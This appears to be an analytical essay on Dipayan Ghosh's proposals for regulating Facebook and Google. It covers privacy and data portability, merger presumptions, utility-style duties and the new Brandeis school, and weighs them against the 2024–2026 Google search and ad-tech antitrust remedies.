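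Ormerod's own argument, that competition can encourage companies to collect more data, is harder to answer. His example is televisions. Vizio and Roku sold sets at or below cost and made their money by tracking what people watched. LG and Samsung saw how much the data was worth and expanded their own tracking, although competition might have led more expensive brands to offer privacy instead. Customers noticed the low prices much more than the tracking.

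Privacy rules can also protect the largest firms. Ormerod gives three reasons:

- Complying with the rules requires software, which is expensive to write but cheap to extend to another million users.
- Restrictions on data deprive new companies of something they need to compete, and give established ones an excuse for refusing to share.
- A company with a great deal of data can infer much of what it is no longer allowed to collect.

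Ghosh cites Apple's App Tracking Transparency, which makes iPhone apps ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. He says it helped Meta and Google and hurt smaller companies such as Snap and Pinterest. That seems too simple, since Meta told investors the change would cost it about $10 billion in revenue in 2022. Meta may have done better than its smaller rivals, but it wasn't better off overall.

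Ghosh and Scott had anticipated part of this, warning that expensive regulation could strengthen the dominant companies and suggesting lighter duties for smaller ones. They also noted that the *Los Angeles Times* and *Chicago Tribune* had stopped serving European readers online because they found it so hard to comply with the EU's privacy law. Lighter duties would reduce the cost of compliance, but they wouldn't give a small company a large one's data or ability to draw inferences.

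The deeper disagreement is about consent, because Ormerod doubts that people can judge what companies do with their data, however much information they get. The privacy paradox that Ghosh described supports this doubt, yet the proposed privacy law depends heavily on users' consent and control. The data management services would help, since a good default would protect people who never look at the settings. But some of the private firms built on top of these services would earn money by helping users sell their data, so they would have a strong incentive to make selling easy.

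Ormerod would mostly regulate data practices directly, for example by banning targeted advertising and tightly restricting data brokers. He would reserve competition policy for firms that are too big to regulate effectively. If he is right about consent, Ghosh's two programs can still work together, but strict limits on what any company may do with data should come before rules that make the data easier to move.

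### Mergers and the burden of proof

The Brookings paper proposes two changes to antitrust law, one of which is to lower the burden of proof on plaintiffs, including the government. Courts have tended to assume that wrongly punishing a company does more damage than wrongly leaving it alone, because competitors will eventually erode a monopoly. Simons and Ghosh argue that this assumption rests on discredited economics and leaves out the political harm a platform can do in the meantime.

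Simons and Ghosh give the example of an FTC investigation of Google that ended in 2013 without a case over its search results. Almost every suspicious change Google had made to those results could pass for an attempt to improve them. The two wanted Congress to change the standard if the courts would not, though they didn't specify how much proof should be enough.

The other change concerns mergers. In an ordinary case, the government must first show that a deal is likely to harm competition, usually by defining a market and calculating the companies' combined share. If the companies rebut this, perhaps by showing that new competitors could enter easily, the government has to prove its case with further evidence. Instagram had millions of users in 2012 but no revenue, so a calculation based on sales would have given it almost no market share.

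Simons and Ghosh proposed a rebuttable presumption that acquisitions by dominant internet platforms are anticompetitive. Under this rule, Facebook would have had to prove that buying Instagram was harmless. Nobody could have known in 2012 whether it was, and the side with the burden of proof usually loses when the evidence is thin. Someone would still have to decide which platforms are dominant. A law could set a fixed threshold, such as a number of users. Otherwise the government would face the same argument over market definition that it lost in the Meta case.

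Some invented numbers show the reasoning behind both reforms. Suppose a merger has a 10% chance of eliminating a future competitor, which would cost the public $20 billion, and a 90% chance of producing a $1 billion benefit.

expected harm = 0.1 × $20 billion = $2 billion

expected benefit = 0.9 × $1 billion = $0.9 billion

Blocking the merger would be better for the public on average, even though the merger would probably turn out well. A court that asks only whether harm is likely would allow it. But if the lost competitor were worth $5 billion, the expected harm would fall to $0.5 billion and the merger should go ahead. The case for a presumption therefore depends on how bad the worst mergers are, which is very hard to estimate in advance.

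Critics object that size and concentration are poor predictors of harm. A company may be large because its product is good, and it may buy another company for its engineers or to enter a new business. The acquisitions that Ghosh and Scott listed in 2018 lend this some support. Alongside Instagram and WhatsApp, they include Google's purchases of the phone maker Motorola Mobility for $12.5 billion and the AI laboratory DeepMind for $625 million, neither of which ran a search engine. Google would have had to justify both purchases under a presumption that covered every acquisition.

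The critics' other objection is that acquisitions fund start-ups. Investors accept a high risk of failure partly because a large company might buy the survivors, and Ghosh and Scott noted that many founders build companies in the hope of selling to a dominant firm. If those buyers disappear, some start-ups will never get funding. But a dominant firm can often outbid everyone else because it is also paying to get rid of a competitor. Founders would lose that part of the price, but it isn't obvious that the public would lose anything. A presumption limited to actual and potential competitors would answer much of both objections, although potential competitors can be hard to recognize early, as Instagram was.

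The United States has not adopted Ghosh's presumption. A 2021 House bill, the Platform Competition and Opportunity Act, contained a similar one but didn't become law. The federal merger guidelines of 2023, which don't bind the courts, presume harm when a merger significantly increases concentration and leaves one firm with over 30% of a market. They also warn against mergers that entrench a dominant firm, but the government must prove that a merger would do so. The second Trump administration kept the guidelines when it took office.

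### Sharing Google's search data

The government won its case against Google over search without either reform. In August 2024, Amit Mehta, a federal district judge in Washington, ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly by paying Apple and others to make it the default search engine. Google spent $26.3 billion on these deals in 2021. The deals brought it data as well as revenue. Google was receiving nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals combined, and Mehta found that this volume helped it improve its results. This finding is close to Ghosh's account of how data protects a platform, but Google's offence lay in the contracts that kept the queries coming.

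CBS News' *Google remedy hearing on search monopoly begins today* reported that the Justice Department sought sweeping penalties, including a forced sale of the Chrome browser. In September 2025 Mehta refused to order the sale, but he banned exclusive distribution deals and told Google to give qualified competitors part of its search index and some data about how people use its results. Google must also supply them with search results temporarily while they develop their own. It may still pay to be the default search engine, but Mehta later limited those agreements to one year.

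Generative AI strongly influenced the outcome. Chatbots hardly featured as competitors in the 2023 trial, but by the remedies hearing they were central. Mehta thought AI companies were better placed to challenge Google than almost any search company had been in decades, which made him cautious about more drastic remedies. He also wanted to stop Google from using its position in search to dominate AI. The ban on exclusive deals therefore covers Google's Gemini app, and AI companies that compete in search can qualify for the shared data.

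This is closer to the duty to deal that Ghosh mentioned in 2019 than to data portability, since competitors receive the data without any user requesting it. The conflict with privacy is also sharper here, because small search engines most need data on rare queries, which they seldom see themselves, and those queries are the most likely to identify the person who typed them. If Google removes more of them before sharing the data, it protects users better but helps competitors less.

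Both sides have appealed. The government asked the appeals court to stop Google from sharing search advertising revenue with Apple and other partners, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). The states argued that Google could otherwise use the profits of its illegal conduct to buy future defaults, according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. Google wants the court to overturn the monopoly finding itself, arguing that it competed on the merits, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026).

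The Justice Department and Google asked for a hearing in the search appeal as early as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. They are still disputing in the lower court what the order requires. Google has accused the government of demanding measures that go beyond the order, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

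## Why did Ghosh prefer utility regulation to break-ups, and how does that compare with the new Brandeis school?

Portability, interoperability and merger control are meant to make room for rivals, but Ghosh's main proposal for Facebook is based on the idea that the market may have room for only one company. If so, the government should stop hoping for a rival and regulate Facebook much as it regulates an electricity supplier. Ghosh made this argument in a 2019 Harvard Business Review article, *Don't Break Up Facebook — Treat It Like a Utility*, and developed it a year later in *Terms of Disservice*.

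### From concentration to regulation

Ghosh summarized the book's case for Fitch in four steps:

1. A few firms dominate the consumer internet.
2. Their dominance harms the public.
3. Strong network effects suggest that these firms are natural monopolies.
4. The public should do what it did with earlier natural monopolies and regulate them heavily.

The courts have since accepted the first step for Google's search engine and rejected it for Meta. The third step matters most for the choice of remedy. Ghosh compared Facebook to the electric grid and the railroads, where building a second network alongside the first would be wasteful. "It makes sense to have only one Facebook," Ghosh said, because a duplicate would use investment, engineers and energy to do the same job. An article in the NZ Herald gives a related reason not to break up the company, which is that network effects would push another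 company into the dominant position.

Ghosh thought break-ups might come "somewhere down the line", but he saw the immediate task as recognizing and reducing the companies' power.

The history behind the fourth step is less one-sided than Ghosh suggested. Regulators oversaw AT&T's telephone monopoly for most of the twentieth century, but in 1984 the company split up to settle an antitrust case. As technology changed, long-distance service was opening to competition and no longer looked like a natural monopoly. Local service still did, so the settlement put the two under separate owners.

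### Does one network need one owner?

Economists call a market a natural monopoly when one supplier can serve it at lower cost than two or more could. Suppose a hypothetical social network costs $10 billion a year to run, plus $5 for each user. One company with 200 million users would spend $11 billion. Two companies with 100 million users each would spend $10.5 billion each, or $21 billion in total, to provide the same service.

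Ghosh's evidence is mostly about network effects, which don't necessarily make a large network cheaper to run. Dividing 200 people evenly between two separate networks makes the service less valuable, because only 9,900 of the 19,900 possible pairs can still reach each other. But connecting the two networks restores every pair without merging the companies. Telephone companies connect their networks this way and still compete for subscribers.

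Interoperability offers an answer to the objection that someone who thinks one Facebook is enough has no reason to promote rivals. Several companies could share a network and compete on privacy, design or ranking. But this would also weaken the case for calling Facebook a natural monopoly, because no company would own the network effect if everybody could reach everybody else from any service. The case would then rest on Facebook's fixed costs alone, and regulators might need to police only the connections between companies.

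The natural monopoly argument also has little bearing on the break-up that Facebook's critics wanted. Senator Warren and later the FTC wanted to undo the purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, which had been separate networks with their own users, and hardly anybody proposed splitting Facebook's original network. Ghosh put Facebook and Instagram in different markets, so by that reasoning a sale of Instagram would still have left one Facebook. His own criticism of the purchases seems to support reversing them. He complained that Facebook and Google had reinforced their monopolies by buying companies such as Instagram and DoubleClick, an advertising firm, according to CJR's *Can we make Facebook and Google “democratic utilities?”* (2020).

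### A political basis for utility regulation

Two months after the book came out, Simons and Ghosh made a different case for utility regulation in the Brookings paper, arguing that it doesn't depend on natural monopoly. In their view, a company should answer to the public if it controls infrastructure that shapes citizens' common life, as Facebook and Google do by ranking what people see. Just over half of the outside traffic to news sites came from Google's search results and another 27% from Facebook. In one study they cited, a third of search traffic went to the first result.

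On this view, the control itself is objectionable, even when a company uses it well. When President Trump wrote in 2020 that "when the looting starts, the shooting starts", Twitter hid the post and Facebook left it up. Simons and Ghosh were less interested in which company was right than in each company's power to decide alone.

Their legal model is *Munn v. Illinois*, an 1877 Supreme Court case. Illinois had capped the price of storing grain in Chicago's elevators, which farmers could hardly avoid using. The Court upheld the cap because the elevators were businesses "affected with a public interest". Nine firms controlled the elevators, so the case supports the claim that a utility needn't be a single natural monopolist, although the firms set prices together.

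The later history of *Munn* is less helpful. Simons and Ghosh quote Justice John Marshall Harlan, who used it in the *Civil Rights Cases* (1883) to argue that the law could forbid discrimination in places of amusement. But Harlan was dissenting, and the majority struck down the ban. In *Nebbia v. New York* (1934), the Court abandoned the special category and let states regulate prices in almost any industry for a reasonable purpose. Congress therefore doesn't need *Munn* to regulate Facebook's commercial conduct.

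The political argument has a clear advantage over the economic one because it still holds despite the ruling that Meta has no monopoly, but it is hard to limit. Simons and Ghosh cite with approval a 1926 list of public utilities by the economist John Maurice Clark that included flood prevention, labor legislation and public health. Television networks and newspapers also shape public debate, and TikTok now does so for many young people. Simons and Ghosh set no threshold separating these from Facebook and Google.

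### The four duties

Simons and Ghosh proposed four duties for the two companies, which would probably require new federal legislation.

The duty to respect public values would cover equal access, non-discrimination, safety and privacy. Facebook could no longer let its click predictions steer advertisements for lower-paid jobs to women. The company could choose its own technical solution but would have to explain it to citizens and regulators. Something similar has proved possible. In 2022, Meta settled a Justice Department lawsuit over housing advertisements by agreeing to build a system that narrows differences in sex and estimated race between the people who see an advertisement and those eligible to see it.

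Under the transparency duty, companies would give citizens a plain account of how they rank and remove content, with summary statistics on the results, but would not have to publish source code. Regulators could demand training data, the inputs to an algorithm and the outcome it is meant to predict. The outcome is probably the most useful of these, because a regulator could see from it whether a feed is designed to increase time spent, purchases or something else. Researchers approved by the regulator could use anonymized data to check the companies' claims.

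Firewalls would separate advertising from decisions about public debate, as newspapers separate their advertising staff from their editors. This seems the weakest of the four duties, because a social feed earns its advertising revenue by choosing what holds people's attention. Separating the ranking team from the advertising staff wouldn't change that if the same executives still set the ranking team's targets.

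The duty of democratic governance is the most original. Citizen juries, small groups that hear evidence and reach a judgment, would help design the algorithms that moderate content. Larger juries would meet occasionally to consider broader questions, such as political advertising. The companies would also hold monthly "mini-publics", recorded discussions on a topic that regulators and executives had agreed on. Simons and Ghosh don't settle whether a company would have to obey a jury. Meta tried something similar in 2022, convening about 6,000 people in 32 countries to discuss bullying in virtual reality, but it kept the final decision.

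Traditional utility regulation also limits prices, which none of the four duties does. Privacy rules might limit the data Facebook takes from users, but nothing in the proposal limits how much of their attention it takes.

Simons and Ghosh don't design a regulator either. Three other people at the Shorenstein Center, Tom Wheeler, Phil Verveer and Gene Kimmelman, proposed one in the same month. Their Digital Platform Agency would write and enforce rules of conduct for large platforms, so the government wouldn't have to wait for harm and then spend years in court. Such an agency could enforce at least the first two duties that Simons and Ghosh propose.

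### How far the new Brandeis school agrees

Ghosh admired the new Brandeis school's members. In *The Business Model*, the first chapter of *Terms of Disservice*, Ghosh (2020) compared the internet's leading critics, including Tim Wu and Barry Lynn, to Thomas Kuhn, the historian who described how scientists give up old paradigms. Lynn is the head of the Open Markets Institute, where Lina Khan once worked.

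Khan's *Amazon's Antitrust Paradox* (2017) is the school's best-known text. Amazon had kept prices low and accepted years of small profits or losses in order to grow, so its conduct passed a test based on prices. Khan argued that this test was inadequate for detecting two dangers, pricing below cost to drive out rivals and Amazon's conflict of interest in running a marketplace where it also sells. Khan suggested that the government could restore competition with tougher rules on pricing and on dominant platforms' expansion into other businesses. Alternatively, it could accept that a platform will dominate and regulate it as a utility, with a duty to treat all sellers alike. Ghosh's proposal for Facebook is close to this second option.

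Wu was keener on break-ups. In *The Curse of Bigness* (2018), he credited the division of AT&T with opening the way for new industries and saw little harm to society in separating Facebook from Instagram and WhatsApp. The legal scholars K. Sabeel Rahman (*The New Utilities*, 2018) and Zephyr Teachout (*Break 'Em Up*, 2020) want both break-ups and utility regulation. They regard break-ups as essential but insufficient, since a smaller platform that sells targeted advertising would still profit from surveillance and inflammatory posts.

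| | Aim of antitrust | Mergers | Break-ups | Utility rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghosh | Protect competition, for political as well as economic reasons | Presume that dominant platforms' deals are harmful | Perhaps later | Main remedy for Facebook and Google |
| Khan | Keep markets open, for the sake of producers and citizens as well as consumers | Restrict dominant platforms' moves into other businesses | Separate a platform from businesses that compete with its users | An alternative where one platform will dominate |
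| Wu | Protect competition and limit private power | Much stricter review | Yes, including Instagram and WhatsApp | Yes for networks, as in net neutrality |
| Rahman and Teachout | Prevent private control of essential services | Limit size and market share | Yes, but not enough alone | Essential, including a ban on targeted advertising |

Ghosh and the new Brandeis school are closer than the choice between utility regulation and break-ups suggests. Simons and Ghosh call this a false choice, because antitrust protects competition while utility rules deal with discrimination, privacy and control of public debate. Their view that antitrust should stick to competition, understood politically, is nearly the same as Wu's.

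Ghosh and the new Brandeis school differ more over size. Followers of Brandeis consider a giant company dangerous even when it is regulated, because it can use its money to influence its regulators. Ghosh worries mainly that giant companies answer to nobody, and making them more accountable might be enough to fix that.

Surprisingly, Ghosh also differs from Rahman and Teachout in that he traced disinformation to the advertising business model, but they would abolish it. They pointed out that Facebook's revenue came to about $25 a year per user, which people could pay as a fee. Americans brought in several times that average, so an American fee would have to be higher, and some people would stop using the service. But a ban would remove the incentive that Simons and Ghosh's firewalls are supposed to contain.

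### Objections to regulating a giant

Like Ormerod, the writer Cory Doctorow worries that compliance costs protect the largest firms, and he called them "a moat" in a discussion with CJR. Simons and Ghosh can fairly reply that the duties they propose would apply only to Facebook and Google. But that doesn't answer Doctorow's further argument that once the government relies on a company to police public debate, it has a reason to keep that company big enough for the job. Ghosh's own description of the bargain, "We'll grant you this monopoly", shows how easily regulation could end up protecting a monopoly.

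Regulators can also come to serve the industry they oversee. Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887 to restrain the railroads, but by the middle of the twentieth century the commission was shielding railroads and trucking companies from competition. The risk seems high in regulating algorithms, because most people who understand Facebook's systems have worked for Facebook or a similar company. Citizen juries and outside researchers would make this kind of capture harder to hide. A break-up carries less of this risk, because regulators have much less to supervise once the sale is complete.

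Free speech is the hardest legal obstacle. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that restricted how platforms moderate content. The majority treated the curation of feeds such as Facebook's as protected expression, like a newspaper's choice of articles, and held that Texas couldn't override it to get a better balance of views. The Court didn't decide whether feeds that respond only to users' behavior are also protected.

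Under this reasoning, courts would probably strike down a jury with binding power over Facebook's ranking. Simons and Ghosh note that the Court has called social media a "modern public square", but that phrase comes from a 2017 case that protected users against a state law and imposed no duty on platforms. Disclosure rules are safer, though in 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made platforms report how they handle categories such as hate speech. Rules on privacy, interoperability and discrimination in job advertisements are the most likely to survive, because they don't require the government to prefer one opinion over another. The proposal would therefore keep most of its economic content but lose much of the democratic governance that made it distinctive.

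### The test case in advertising technology

Break-ups have practical drawbacks of their own, and the government's second case against Google has become the main test of whether a break-up is worth those drawbacks. The case concerns advertisements on other companies' websites. Publishers manage their advertising space with Google's DoubleClick for Publishers (DFP), which grew out of the acquisition that Ghosh had complained about. Advertisers bid through Google's buying tools, and an exchange called AdX runs the auctions.

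In April 2025, Judge Leonie Brinkema, a federal district judge in Virginia, found that Google had illegally monopolized the markets for publisher ad servers and ad exchanges and had unlawfully tied its ad server, DFP, to its exchange, AdX. One of the practices in the case, known as Last Look, let AdX see the best rival bid before making its own. If a rival exchange offered $2 for an ad space and a buyer on AdX was willing to pay $3, AdX could win with $2.01. Without seeing the rival's bid, the buyer might have offered $2.50, which would have earned the publisher 49 cents more.

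The Justice Department and 17 states asked Brinkema to make Google sell both AdX and DFP. Government lawyers warned that Google could otherwise manipulate its algorithms "in ways too difficult to detect", according to ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026). Google replied that the exchange handled 55 million requests a second and had to keep working.

Brinkema refused the sale on 2 September 2026. In an opinion unsealed two weeks later, she called it "neither realistic nor needed", as TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law* reported, and added that AI might disrupt the industry before a long break-up was complete. Her other reasons, according to Montoya's *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (2026), were that the separation would be complex, that courts don't normally order a sale to cure an unlawful tie, and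 that the government had no committed buyer. Interested companies had testified, but they wouldn't commit to buying AdX before examining it. The last reason seems harsh, since few buyers would commit without an inspection.

The judge chose rules of conduct instead. Google must connect both AdX and DFP to Prebid, an open-source bidding system, and AdX must send real-time bids to rival ad servers, according to the Department of Justice (2026). Google's buying tool AdWords may not favor Google's own exchange unless an advertiser's goals require it. A monitor and a technical committee will check compliance. The rules last six years, although the government asked for fifteen. They don't cover DV360, the tool that large advertisers use.

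This is a small version of what Ghosh wanted, requiring interoperability, non-discrimination and disclosure without breaking up the company. The government's warning about hidden manipulation therefore applies to Ghosh's proposal too. Montoya objects that Google had repeatedly invented new tactics after dropping old ones, and had violated remedies ordered by authorities abroad. For example, Google ended Last Look in 2019, but in the same year it stopped publishers from setting a higher minimum price for AdX than for other exchanges. A permanent regulator with access to the auction data could respond to the next tactic faster than a court could. But the best argument for a sale is that a separately owned exchange would have much less reason to favor Google.

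The ruling may not be final. The Justice Department has not ruled out appealing the refusal to order a break-up, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*. Google has its own appeal, and publishers suing it in New York say that appeal shouldn't delay their trial, according to Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'*.

Europe could still go further. In September 2025, the European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising technology and said a break-up might resolve the conflict of interest, but asked Google to propose a solution first (Euractiv, *Un an après, l’UE bute à nouveau sur le démantèlement*, 2026). Kirkwood (2026), in *Can the EU Still Break Up Google?*, asks whether a sale ordered only by the EU would be technically and legally feasible.

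American agencies have failed in all three of their attempts to break up large technology companies, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. Trials against Apple and Amazon are still to come. The FTC brought the Amazon case in 2023, when Khan was its chair.
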